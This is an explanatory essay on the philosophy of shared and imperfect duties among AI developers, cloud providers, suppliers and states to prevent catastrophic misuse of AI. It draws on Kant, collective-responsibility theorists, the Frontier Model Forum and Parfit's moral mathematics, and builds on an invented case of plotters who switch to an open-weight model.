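# Shared and partial duties to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI

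## What does it mean for a duty to be shared, partial or imperfect?

Catastrophic misuse of AI occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass death or comparable damage. Those people are the wrongdoers, but companies that develop AI models, cloud providers (companies that rent out the computers on which models are trained or run), suppliers of materials, and states may be able to stop them. A duty of prevention is shared when several such parties are responsible for the same outcome, and partial when each owes only a contribution to preventing it. Philosophers studied such duties long before AI, mainly using the examples of drowning children, famine, climate change and mass atrocity.

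Suppose four people plan an attack meant to kill thousands. They put questions to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's own machines, so the developer can see the conversations and close the account. The model refuses to answer some of the questions. The four then download an open-weight model from another developer. Anyone can copy and run the trained parameters of such a model, and the developer cannot recall them. The four rent computers from a cloud provider to run the model, and buy materials from a supplier that sells the same goods every day to honest customers. Two of the four live in one state and two in another.

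Each outsider knows only a small part of the story. At the hosted developer, an automatic filter has marked the account for review, but nobody has read it yet. The open-weight developer has seen nothing since it published the model. The cloud provider has a record of a payment card and the machine-hours used. The supplier noticed that a new customer placed a large order. The police in each state have an old tip about one member. Each of these facts has a likely innocent explanation, and nobody has looked at them together.

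Each of the four has a duty not to murder, and any state may use force to hold them to it. It is much less clear what the others owed, and to whom.

### Determinate, assigned, enforceable

People can mean several things when they call a duty "imperfect", and it helps to distinguish these meanings before asking what the firms and states in the case owed.

Duties vary in how much they specify. A perfect duty specifies what its bearer must do, for whom and when, as when a borrower owes a certain sum to a certain lender on a certain day. An imperfect duty is a real duty that leaves open who must act, for whom, when or how much. An unassigned duty is an imperfect duty that leaves open who must act. Separately, a duty is unenforceable when no one has the power or the standing to compel an actor to perform it. An actor may have one without the other, as with a court in a collapsed state that has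 standing but no power, or a gang that has power but no standing.

| Everyday duty | Counterpart in the case | Is the content settled? | Is the bearer settled? | Can anyone compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying a bank loan | The supplier must record each buyer's name, where a statute says so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a promise that nobody witnessed | The hosted developer has promised to read flagged accounts within a day, and no law holds it to that | Yes | Yes | No |
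| Driving with due care | The cloud provider must take "reasonable" steps to know its customers, where a statute says so | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Giving to the poor | The open-weight developer should put some effort into making its models harder to misuse | No | Yes | No |
| Serving on a jury | One of the two states must lead the investigation, and a treaty lets a joint body choose which | Yes | Only after the choice | Only after the choice |
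| Pulling one child from a pond with ten swimmers on the bank | Someone should warn the police, and any of several firms could | Yes | No | No |
| Stopping massacres abroad | Someone should look for plots like this one, among more leads than anyone can follow | No | No | No |

The duty to drive with due care shows that a duty can be vague and still enforceable, since courts enforce open standards every day. Jury service shows the only real dependency among the properties, which is that an enforcer has to pick a particular person before compelling anyone to act. The pond case is debatable, because one could say that each of the ten swimmers already has a duty to jump in unless another has done so. The duty would then be conditional from the start rather than unassigned.

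The term "imperfect" originally concerned enforcement. *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* (Schroeder 2013) traces it to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, for whom a perfect right could be enforced by force and an imperfect right could not, although its holder was still owed something. Samuel Pufendorf adopted the distinction and explained it in a passage reproduced in Liberty Matters' *On Duty Perfect and Imperfect*. Some rules allow society to exist, while others only improve it, and enforcing the second kind by war or lawsuit would do more harm than leaving them unenforced. Charity was considered unenforceable for that reason. By Pufendorf's test, however, preventing mass death looks like a duty that society needs in order to exist, and therefore a candidate for compulsion even while nobody has settled who must carry it out.

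Later writers gave "imperfect duty" other meanings, but the old one remained in use. Some call a duty imperfect when no particular person has a right to its performance. Schroeder counts John Stuart Mill and Onora O'Neill among them. Schroeder finds almost no agreement on what the term means, and cites a survey that distinguishes eight accounts but omits several others.

So people easily shift from one sense of "imperfect" to another when they argue. *Humanitarian Intervention as a Duty* rejects the objection that a duty to intervene against atrocities would be imperfect and "therefore" neither assigned to any specific actor nor demandable of one. That follows only if the duty leaves open who must act. A duty that leaves open how much to do still falls on somebody, and others can ask that party what it has done. The open-weight developer in the case cannot claim to be free to spend nothing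 on safeguards because no one has told it how much to spend.

### Kant's imperfect duties and the modern ones

The distinction between perfect and imperfect duties is now usually associated with Immanuel Kant, who drew it in yet another way. He tested maxims, the policies on which people act, by asking whether everyone could live by them. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (Hope, 2022) explains the two ways a maxim can fail this test. Someone who makes false promises relies on others to treat promises as binding while he exempts himself, so his policy undermines the practice it needs. Kant calls the duty to reject such a policy perfect. A policy of never helping anyone does not undermine itself in this way, since a world without help is conceivable. But a person who has needs of his own can adopt it only by claiming that his needs count and other people's do not, so the duty to reject it is imperfect.

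On Hope's reading, imperfect duties require more judgement in practice than perfect ones. A person can avoid stealing from anyone but cannot help everyone, and so has to choose whom to help and how to fit this around other duties. Hope imagines three men on separate rocks as the tide comes in, and a rescuer who has time to reach only two. A rescuer who saves two has done everything morally required and has not wronged the third. The third man therefore had no right to be rescued, and neither did the other two. If that is correct, firms in the invented case could fail badly in their duties of prevention without violating any victim's rights, provided those duties are imperfect in Kant's sense.

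Kant did not use enforceability to distinguish perfect from imperfect duties. He put the duties that a legal order may coerce people to fulfil in a separate class, duties of right. Hope, following the Kant scholar Marcus Willaschek, treats these as only some of the perfect duties.

Philosophers disagree about how much freedom an imperfect duty leaves. Rigorists such as Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld hold that a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty stands in the way. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends the latitudinal reading, on which a person may sometimes decline for the sake of an ordinary interest. He points out that Kant describes a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination, which suggests that imperfect duties do allow some. He also appeals to Kant's test of whether a person can will that everyone follow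 a policy. Kant's example rules out a policy of never helping, but it does not rule out helping often while declining on some occasions and when the burden is heavy. A person can will that everyone follow this milder policy without contradiction, even though help would then be uncertain.

Put the hosted developer in the rigorist's hands and it may not delay the review of flagged accounts merely to ship a product sooner. On Galvin's reading it sometimes may, provided that it has really made the prevention of harm one of its ends. Neither reading lets it off altogether. (Both assume that a firm can have ends. Philosophers call a firm or a state a group agent when it has its own procedure for forming decisions and acting on them.)

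With Kant's imperfect duties, it is always clear who has the duty. Everyone must help others, but whom to help, when and how much are left open. Writers on the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that other states must act when a government fails to shield its people from atrocities, use the term more broadly. They call this duty imperfect because it leaves open not only which victims come first when several atrocities are under way at once, as Kant's duty might, but also which state must act. When a company grants that it has "an imperfect duty" to prevent misuse, it may therefore be accepting a duty with room for judgement, or it may be hinting that the duty could turn out to be somebody else's.

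The same ambiguity affects a disagreement over whether to turn imperfect duties into perfect ones. Hope thinks this is impossible on Kant's criteria, because a maxim that fails in one way does not come to fail in the other. Ang (2015), in *Kant and the Responsibility to Protect*, insists that imperfect duties are not optional but opposes converting the responsibility to protect into a perfect duty, arguing that meritorious action and virtue would lose their meaning. *Perfecting Imperfect Duties* (1996), a business ethics article, makes what sounds like the opposite recommendation, that firms should act together to make their indeterminate duties definite. It expects this to reduce the temptation to moral laxity, leave fewer gaps and overlaps, and assure each firm that its competitors are doing their fair share.

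Hope's point and the business ethicist's are compatible. If the two developers agree that each will read flagged accounts within a day, their promise creates a new perfect duty and leaves the general duty to help others unchanged. Ang's worry about virtue is a real objection to removing all discretion from ordinary kindness, but it seems a weak reason to leave thousands of people dependent on a company's judgement about when to help.

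Schroeder questions whether a duty that leaves so much open can require anything at all. A duty is by definition something one must do. If it requires no particular amount of effort, there is no duty. If it requires some minimum, then the duty is simply to give that amount, and no latitude remains. Defining the duty as a list of alternatives, such as giving a certain amount to one charity, twice as much to another, or fifty hours at a food bank, restores the choice. But then every duty is imperfect, as the philosopher Michael Stocker noticed, since a debtor can also repay $500 in many combinations of notes. Schroeder responds by treating beneficence as a duty held primarily by groups.

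The argument works against a company that claims to take misuse seriously but won't state the minimum it must do. However, it shows only that a minimum must exist, not that anyone can state it in advance. Courts that apply a standard of reasonable care routinely find the minimum case by case.

Circumstances can also remove the latitude that an imperfect duty allows. Schroeder borrows Peter Singer's well-known comparison between a passer-by who can save a drowning child by ruining a $250 suit and someone who can save a starving stranger abroad with a $250 cheque. On the usual analysis, both cases call for beneficence, but the duty to save the drowning child becomes perfect. The hosted developer can move from the second situation to the first in an afternoon. While the flagged account is one of thousands, the developer has to decide how many to read and in what order. Once an employee has read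 the conversation and understood what the four intend, the developer no longer has latitude about whether to act.

### Before the attack and after it

Before an attack, asking who is responsible means asking who should be doing what to prevent it, while people who ask afterwards usually want to know whom to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) calls the first kind of responsibility forward-looking and the second backward-looking. It also counts remedying harm as forward-looking, which is slightly awkward, since parties often owe repair because of what they did. Repair belongs with blame when it is owed because of the repairer's own fault, and with prevention when it is owed only because the party is well placed to help.

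Legal theorists make the same distinction. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates it with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister dead. One can ask what responsibility the marksmen and their commanders bear for the death, or what they were responsible for before anyone fired, which included the safety of bystanders, relatives and the police themselves.

The two kinds are connected because blame normally requires wrongdoing. *The Food Warden*, a study of how to distribute responsibility for safety in synthetic biology, notes that a party can do wrong by breaking a duty or by failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility. It borrows from the philosopher Robert Goodin the idea that a duty prescribes a defined action and a responsibility prescribes an outcome. In the invented case, the supplier might have a duty to record the buyer's name and a responsibility to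 see that its goods do not reach murderers. If it recorded the name and had no reason to suspect anything, it helped to cause the deaths but did nothing wrong. If nobody had the task of putting the scraps of information together before the attack, it is hard to blame any one party afterwards for not doing so.

Whose task it was depends in turn on whether the duty belonged to a group or to its members. An orchestra owes its audience a symphony even though no violinist owes one. Similarly, the hosted developer may owe the public a working review system, while a reviewer on its staff owes eight hours of careful reading and perhaps a complaint to her manager when the queue grows too long. We cannot work out from the group's duty alone what each member must do, or whom to blame if the group fails.

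A company can at least hold the duty and divide it up, but "AI developers" are an unorganised group with no common decision procedure. Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, defends duties that individuals in such groups hold jointly, which are neither the duties of a group agent nor those of each person singly. Igneski, in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, argues that if a group can prevent a harm and its members know or should know this, the group has a duty to prevent it, and the members' own duties derive from the group's. Both want to avoid concluding that no one had a duty to stop the four even though the parties together could have.

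### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the backward-looking version of that result its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual responses were to assign responsibility by position in the hierarchy or to hold the collective responsible, and he thought both distorted the notion of responsibility. He instead defended holding people personally responsible if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

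Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies these criteria strictly. He argues that ignorance does not excuse anyone who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. He also rejects the plea that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone involved, and no one would be responsible. Yet he concedes that even after an inquiry has assigned each individual a fair share of blame, the shares together may fall far short of accounting for the disaster.

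Thompson's example of an attack that nobody prevented is September 11, 2001. The US commission that investigated it interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but declined on principle to blame individuals, saying it wanted a full account and lessons for the future. Thompson finds this puzzling, because a full account would seem to include who failed to do what. One of the co-chairs later gave a plainer reason, that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

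Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors later defined the problem more strongly than Thompson did. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they say it arises when one can reasonably hold the collective responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. Thompson described a difficulty in finding the responsible people, which a patient investigator may overcome, whereas on van de Poel's definition there may be no such person to find. The case of the four could fit either description. If the hosted developer's managers had let the review queue grow for months, a good inquiry would discover that. If every party acted sensibly on the little information it had, the inquiry would find no individual at fault.

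In ordinary commercial use, the knowledge needed to prevent an AI product from causing harm can be split among several companies. For example, a bank might buy an AI agent from a software firm that adapted it from a large developer's model, and the agent might then harm a customer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not what others will use it for, while the bank knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. The software firm is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet it customises the model for the setting in which harm occurs. None of the three has all the relevant knowledge or controls the whole chain. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but give the others duties in line with their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity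 to prevent harm. They are writing about accidents in regulated businesses. In a case of misuse, knowledge is even more divided because the user hides his purpose from everyone else in the chain.

Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to look for dangerous gaps in an organisation and fix them or recommend changes, rather than relying on blame after the event. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because insiders learn most from the colleagues they are supposed to judge. If they neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. But someone must have the authority to create the post. The hosted developer's board has it within that company, but no one has it over the whole group of two developers, a cloud provider, a supplier and two states.

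## Can a duty belong to actors who are not organised as one body?

A commentator who writes that AI developers must leave murderers no usable model gives a duty to a group with no board, no budget and no way of reaching a decision. Some philosophers think that no such duty can exist. Their argument is short:

1. A duty is a duty to do something.
2. Only an agent can do anything.
3. An unorganised group is not an agent.
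4. So an unorganised group has no duties.

Stephanie Collins, in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, applies this argument to "polluters", "the affluent" and "the international community". Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, adds the practical complaint that someone who wants to know what to do about climate change learns nothing from hearing that humanity must act, because humanity cannot take the advice.

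Both accept some claims about what groups should do as shorthand for what each member should do. If a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains, "the customers should not complain" means that each customer should not complain. When a malaria charity asks the public for money, it means that each person should give, because every extra net helps. Lawford-Smith objects only when what one person should do depends on what the others do. For example, if three friends find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push, and two refuse because they dislike the driver, the third has no duty to push alone.

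"AI developers must not knowingly help a poisoner" is shorthand for a duty that each developer has and can meet without asking anyone. "AI developers must leave a poisoner no usable model" is different, because no developer can achieve that alone.

### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has a picture of how things are and aims for how they should be, and acts on the picture to further the aims. To be an agent, a group needs some way of turning its members' views into views of its own. Counting votes may not be enough. Suppose three managers at the hosted developer must decide whether to report the four plotters to the police, and company policy requires a report if the plan is serious and the plotters could carry it out. One manager believes both. Another thinks the plan is serious but too difficult for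 them. The third thinks they could do it but are only writing a novel. Two of the three managers think the plan is serious and two think it is feasible, but two vote against reporting. The company needs a rule for such cases. If the rule is to vote on the two conditions and accept what follows, the company reports the plot even though most of its managers would not.

Collins, who draws on List and Pettit, therefore looks for a decision procedure distinct from the members' own, which the group uses to keep its beliefs and goals consistent with one another. Pettit and David Schweikard had earlier worked out what members must do to create such a group. They must jointly adopt goals and a procedure for adding others, settle on judgements to guide their action and a procedure for developing these, and determine who acts for the group on each occasion. Lawford-Smith thinks this is too strict, because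 one founder can do most of it. In her version, somebody sets out compatible goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people let these guide their own decisions, and somebody assigns the roles.

The hosted developer passes all these tests, while "AI developers" as a whole passes none. But the organisation required can be quite minimal. Gunnar Björnsson points out in *Group duties without decision-making procedures* that Collins's book *Group Duties* (2019) treats even a few friends who settle things by talking them over as a group agent. Strangers on a riverbank could become one within a minute if one of them started giving out tasks and the others went along.

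### Bystanders who fail to organise

Virginia Held asked in a 1970 article whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. She argued that bystanders can be responsible as a group for failing to act together if any reasonable person could see what they should do. If the right course was not obvious, they may still be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one. Hans Bernhard Schmid, who reworks her case, thinks responsibility depends on the right kind of practical knowledge, so strangers who know what they should be doing together are open to blame even if they never teamed up.

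Held was more cautious later, in a 1998 passage that Radenovic (2024) quotes. She named states and corporations among the first candidates for group responsibility, and said that the responsibility of a random gathering would be distributed among its members. Radenovic finds this wording careless, because responsibility for calmly watching someone drown does not divide among the watchers.

Blaming bystanders for failing to organise implies that somebody had a duty to organise. If that duty fell on the group, the sceptic can again object that the group could not act before it was organised. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins argues that each individual can have a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, which then acquires the duty to act. In her later book, reviewed by Gendreau (2020), she divides groups into combinations, coalitions, and collectives,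 and argues that only collectives bear duties. Collectives have both shared goals and a shared decision procedure. When people say that a looser group has a duty, Collins takes them to mean that each member must take steps towards the outcome while prompting the others to respond, or at least express willingness to do so.

The sceptic can accept all of this, but it has the odd consequence that, until somebody organises the bystanders, each has a duty to start organising and nobody has a duty to get the drowning man out. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, regards this as the obvious drawback of such views, and reports that Lawford-Smith thinks it worth accepting. Lawford-Smith's remedy is to prepare for emergencies by raising people who respond readily to one another and by building groups that already have a framework for action.

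### Duties that several agents hold together

Schwenkenbecher argues that several agents can hold a duty together without the group being an agent itself. In her main example, ten passers-by see a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car that none of them can lift alone but that they can lift together. She thinks they hold the duty to rescue him jointly, in the way that two pianists play a duet.

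She argues that such a duty is more than a sum of individual duties to help. Suppose three people are present, and a heavy table takes two to lift, and a third person would get in the way. The three can't each have a duty to lift, and nothing determines which two must. She suggests that the three together have a duty to ensure that two lift and one keeps clear, and each person's task follows from that.

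Schwenkenbecher's conditions for a joint duty mostly concern what each person has reason to think. Each must have reason to believe that the best option is one they can only carry out together, and reason to include it among the options and work out her own part from it. Schwenkenbecher calls this we-reasoning. They must also be able to do the job together without undue burden, and have no more important duty. In *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (2021), she requires only that a sufficiently large subset reach the relevant conclusion, so the duty can hold even if one stubborn member does not. People can do something together only if each could act with a view to combining her action with the others'. She therefore thinks that people during the industrial revolution could not jointly have prevented global warming. They could have burned less coal, but they could not have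 meant this as a contribution to preventing the harm because they did not know of it.

Schwenkenbecher's account implies, uncomfortably, that the companies in the invented case have no joint duty to stop these four people, because no company has reason to think that a joint problem exists. They may well have a joint duty to set up a channel for comparing suspicions, because any of them could know that such plots are possible and that the signs would be scattered across companies. She also notes that public information campaigns can create a joint ability that was missing. A published report of how one plot passed through several companies might do the same for these firms.

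Björnsson's view is further from the sceptic's. In *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014), he imagines Alice, Bertha and Claudia, who live around a lake and discover that the solvent they use on their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the three stop using it. Alice cannot save the fish if the other two carry on, and she isn't needed if they both stop. It is therefore hard to say that she, or either of the others, has an obligation to save them. Yet if all three carry on out of laziness, the death of the fish is surely their fault.

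He argues that a group has an obligation to do something if members who cared as much as morality can require of them would, in a normal way, ensure that it happened. In a later handbook chapter, *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (2019), he adds that the thing must be morally important. Only the members, not the group itself, need to be able to think and care. The same definition covers a single person, whom he treats as a group of one, so he finds shared obligations no more mysterious than individual ones.

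Björnsson also argues that Collins and Schwenkenbecher require too much organisation. The passengers on a small ferry could capsize it by all moving to one side together, and they have an obligation not to. They can meet it by sitting quietly, without organising or reasoning about what the passengers should do. Developers might similarly share an obligation not to all drop their safeguards in a price war, and could fulfil it without speaking to one another.

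Collins argues that fulfilling a duty, as opposed to happening to act in line with it, involves a decision, and that a group can decide only if it has a procedure. Björnsson replies with the example of a destitute woman who never considers keeping a stranger's wallet, and so fulfils her duty without deciding anything. Collins could stretch "decision" to include whatever went on in the woman's mind, but then it is unclear why it should exclude what happens when strangers form a human chain to reach a swimmer, each adjusting to the people beside him. This reply seems right for simple rescues, but it helps less when the danger is hidden. In the invented case, most of the work would be finding out that there is a plot.

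For Björnsson, actors share an obligation to achieve a result only if proper concern on their part would *ensure* it. If it would give only a chance of success, he thinks morality demands at most that they try. Even very conscientious firms could miss four careful plotters, so on his account the firms share an obligation to try to stop such attacks, but perhaps not an obligation to succeed.

### What one company should do tomorrow morning

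Suppose the attack is still a month away. The cloud provider's compliance officer has a record of an odd payment card and some machine-hours, but no proof of anything.

On Held's view, she should worry that an inquiry would later find all the companies like hers open to blame, if they obviously needed a way to compare warnings and none of them had proposed one. Collins would have her ring the two developers, ask what they would need to share information lawfully, and suggest a small body with a rule for deciding when to call the police. Schwenkenbecher would have her first ask what all these companies could best do together. If the answer is to pool warnings, she should start preparing the cloud provider's records in a form the others can use, and press them to do the same.

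Björnsson is the least directive, since he says he aims to make sense of shared obligations rather than to tell individuals what to do when others may not help. He does offer one principle of action, which is that when people would be more likely to achieve something important if they knew how willing the others were, each has some obligation to show that she is ready, perhaps by making an explicit offer or a modest first contribution. The compliance officer could offer to share her own records first. She should also consider whether acting alone would make things worse, as in a version of the lake case where one person stopping only makes the fish die sooner. Closing the account without telling anyone might send the four to another provider and lose the only trace of them.

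So all four philosophers would probably tell her to make the call by ten o'clock, and a company need not settle the metaphysics first. They disagree about how to describe the failure if everyone makes such calls half-heartedly and nothing comes of them. Collins can say that each company neglected its duty to organise. Björnsson can add that the companies together failed to try to stop the attack, which a victim's family may feel is closer to what went wrong.

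### Filling collective duty gaps

A group agent can also cause harm that no member seems to have a duty to remedy. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. A Royal Commission found that the aircraft had been on an incorrect flight path, and blamed the airline's incompetent administrative procedures more than the people who made the mistake. Collins calls such a case a collective duty gap, because someone ought to remedy the harm but no member did anything serious enough to owe the remedy. She thinks climate change leaves a similar gap among polluters, who are not organised at all.

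Looking harder for individual wrongs may not fill the gap. Employees may have been careless with the information they supplied, but they may also have acted reasonably on the evidence they had. If the directors should have demanded better checks, they are at fault, but repairing the harm will probably also mean pay cuts or longer hours for people below them who did nothing wrong. Somebody may be to blame for a structure in which innocent actions together cause a disaster, but in a large organisation, usually no single member controls how its powers are divided.

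Another approach is to say that the members did wrong jointly. Christopher Kutz holds that a person who intentionally takes part in what others do is accountable for the harm they do together, regardless of how much difference that person made. Collins replies with the example of two people on opposite sides of the Earth who each intend to carry out a socialist revolution with whoever else intends it. If one of them hurts somebody, the other is not the author of that harm, since neither controls or influences the other. A joint duty also does not imply that each member has a duty, just as a wall being ten metres tall does not imply that each brick is.

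Collins also does not base the duty on ability or benefit. If a rival airline, Qantas, were far richer than Air New Zealand and gained passengers because of the crash, it still would not owe the victims' families support. She wants a principle that mostly picks out members of the group that did the harm.

Her own principle has three conditions and a conclusion:

1. Two or more people have exchanged commitments to respond positively to some permissible end, for example by pursuing or supporting it.
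2. Harm results from something that one of them reasonably does in response to that end, or from several such actions added together.
3. No individual's harmful or wrongful conduct can justify an individual duty to remedy the harm.
4. Then each of them has a duty, owed partly to the others, to take on costs in remedying it.

A commitment here can be much less formal than a promise. It invites others to rely on a person and gives them standing to hold her to account, and it may develop gradually or arise from a glance. Collins argues that people who exchange commitments already owe each other support. If two friends have both committed to cutting their emissions and one gets a puncture while cycling, the other should help mend it. She thinks that paying for harm a friend reasonably causes while acting on the commitment is the same kind of support, a sort of insurance that people take out when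 they commit themselves.

In Collins's example, Bert and Charles have promised each other to put on free concerts in the town square. Bert, taking reasonable care, drops his piano on Anne's foot and cannot pay her hospital bill. Collins thinks Charles ought to help, or at least that he has more of a duty than an unconnected passer-by. Many readers will agree, though perhaps because they picture the two men as partners in a small business. It is less obvious that agreeing to put on concerts means agreeing to insure a friend against accidents. The principle also applies only when Bert acts reasonably, so Charles would owe nothing under it if Bert had thrown the piano down the steps.

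The principle leaves some members out on purpose. A cabin cleaner at the airline may never have committed to its profits or its safety record, while a safety engineer may have committed to safety and detest the pursuit of profit. To decide who has committed to what, Collins would ask whether a reasonable person who knew the culture would think that an exchange had taken place, and whether the members would admit it on honest reflection. She concedes that some people involved will have no duty and that the duties of the rest may not add up to full repair. (She also defends duties of this kind against the charge that they make people pay for others' failures, an argument that belongs to the wider dispute over taking up the slack.)

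### From repair to prevention

Collins's principle concerns harm that has already happened. Nobody can repair mass death, so a theory of misuse needs duties that apply earlier. The obvious amendment is to replace "harm results" with "harm is likely to result", and "remedying" with "preventing". This change seems fair to people who have exchanged commitments, since anyone who must help remedy an accident has good reason to help prevent it. For example, Charles should mention a loose wheel on the piano if he sees one.

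Misuse fits the other conditions badly. The third condition fails because the four plotters are individual wrongdoers, and their wrongs can justify duties of repair. A defender of the principle could count only wrongs by those who exchanged the commitments. But the principle also requires reasonable conduct, so if one developer carelessly released a dangerous model, the others would have no duty under the principle to help contain the danger, even though their help would matter most then.

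The principle also misses anyone who has not committed to anything, including an open-weight developer that avoids industry bodies, a supplier that has never thought about AI, and a company that stayed out of every agreement to escape such duties. Collins regards it as a merit that people keep some control over the duties they acquire. That is attractive when deciding who should pay for a crash, but it is hard to see why a company that could easily warn the police should have to do so only if it has first joined something. Her objection to relying on ability also loses its force here. It seems wrong to make Qantas pay for another airline's crash, but if Qantas had known that the aircraft was heading for a mountain, it should have radioed the pilots.

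Mutual support is the part of her account that carries over best to AI developers, and it applies even when there has been no accident. If two developers have committed to each other to prevent misuse, and the first discovers a trick that gets past the second's safeguards, the first ought to tell the second. The commitment can even give the second developer grounds for complaint if it finds out too late.

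### A firm, a state, "AI developers" and the Frontier Model Forum

The hosted developer can have a duty to read flagged accounts, because it can decide to hire reviewers and then do so. Collins (2017), in *Duties of group agents and group members*, asks whether a group agent's failure to do its duty implies that some member failed too. Erebus suggests that it need not. Inside the company, the amended principle would give a duty to people who have committed to its safety work. A safety engineer who notices that nobody's job includes the overnight queue should raise it, and perhaps cover a few nights herself. A receptionist who has made no such commitment would not have the same duty under the principle, though ordinary decency might lead her to mention the problem if she knew about it.

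A state can likewise have a duty to investigate, even if the tip about one plotter is held in an office that no minister knows about. The two states in the case do not form a single agent. If their police forces set up a joint team under one chief, the team could have duties of its own, and each state could complain if the other withheld its file.

On Collins and Lawford-Smith's view, "AI developers" strictly have no duties as a group. Collins distinguishes three kinds of group, and developers would count as a coalition rather than a mere combination only if they shared a goal. Some of them probably do, while others don't. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, finds the three kinds too rigid and proposes starting from what people know. This approach suits AI developers better. Two rival developers that have both seen the same trick defeat their safeguards may have a joint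 duty to act on it, even if they have never agreed on a goal.

The industry has also built a body of the kind that Lawford-Smith recommends. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (2023) as an industry organisation for the safe development of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's news list shows no later member up to February 2026, so it appears to have had six members in late 2026. Three of these, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also large cloud providers. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. In late 2026 the Forum was also taking public comments, until December 21, on a framework for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

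The Frontier Model Forum has goals, staff who act for it and a way of consulting its members, so it plausibly counts as a group agent that can have duties to do what is within its power, such as passing on a warning quickly. Its power over members looks slight. Its *Membership* conditions require each firm to acknowledge safety risks publicly, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, but the firm would impose the delay, not the Forum. Each firm also commits to at least three years of funding and participation. If the Forum can only urge a member to reconsider a dangerous release, it can hardly have a duty to stop that release.

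The information-sharing agreement comes close to an exchange of commitments in Collins's sense, and it concerns prevention. A member that learned of a serious jailbreak within the agreement's scope and told nobody would have let the other five down, even if no attack followed. If the hosted developer in the invented case were a member, it could warn the others about the questions its model refused to answer. But the warning might never reach an open-weight developer outside the Forum, with which the hosted developer has exchanged no commitments. Since 2023 the Forum has welcomed other organisations that develop frontier models and are willing to collaborate, so an eligible open-weight developer could follow Collins's advice by applying to join. The supplier of materials does not develop models, so someone would have to set up a different body for it.

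## Does one actor's safeguard matter if a misuser can go elsewhere?

When the hosted model refused to answer some of their questions, the four plotters downloaded another one. A manager at the hosted developer might conclude that the refusals were a waste of money. She could argue as follows:

1. If our model refuses, the plotters will use another model.
2. The other model will help them just as much.
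3. So our refusal does not affect the attack.
4. A company has reason to pay for a safeguard only if the safeguard affects what happens.
5. So we have no reason to pay for this one.

The argument from futility holds that a safeguard is pointless if a misuser can go elsewhere, and people apply it to public policy as well as to single companies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. Two months later Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. *The Hugging Face Hack*, a paper from the think tank ORF Middle East, claims that restrictions have moved the frontier elsewhere rather than reducing attacks, and that Chinese laboratories now lead in releasing open-weight models.

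Even if the argument that a misuser can go elsewhere is sound, it doesn't permit the developer to knowingly help the plotters. Each developer can avoid doing that whatever its competitors do. The argument would, however, weaken the case for burdensome preventive work, such as paying reviewers and running filters that sometimes annoy honest chemists.

### Acts that make no difference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. If we count only the difference each gunman makes, neither has harmed him. Parfit thought this conclusion absurd and traced it to a mistake in "moral mathematics". Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* describes the mistake as assuming that, when we judge an act by its effects, only the effects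 of that single act count. Parfit held that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

Parfit then had to say which set of acts matters. If a passer-by sneezes as the gunmen fire, the sneeze is one of three acts that together kill a man, but it is not wrong. He chose the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which leaves out the sneezer. If two developers each give the plotters everything they need, the group includes both. If one refuses and the other helps, it includes only the one that helps. So the manager cannot excuse her company by pointing to a competitor that could make the same excuse. The International Court of Justice has said something similar about states whose combined efforts might have averted a genocide.

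Parfit also discussed harms too small for anyone to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current reaching each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but after a thousand presses all are in agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees, but considers his three main arguments highly questionable, including his claim that a pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice.

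Parfit later changed his mind about sets of acts. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his own, and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences, and begins by distinguishing objective from subjective rightness. That distinction helps with the gunmen because neither could be sure that the other would fire and hit, so each took a serious risk of being the one whose shot made the difference.

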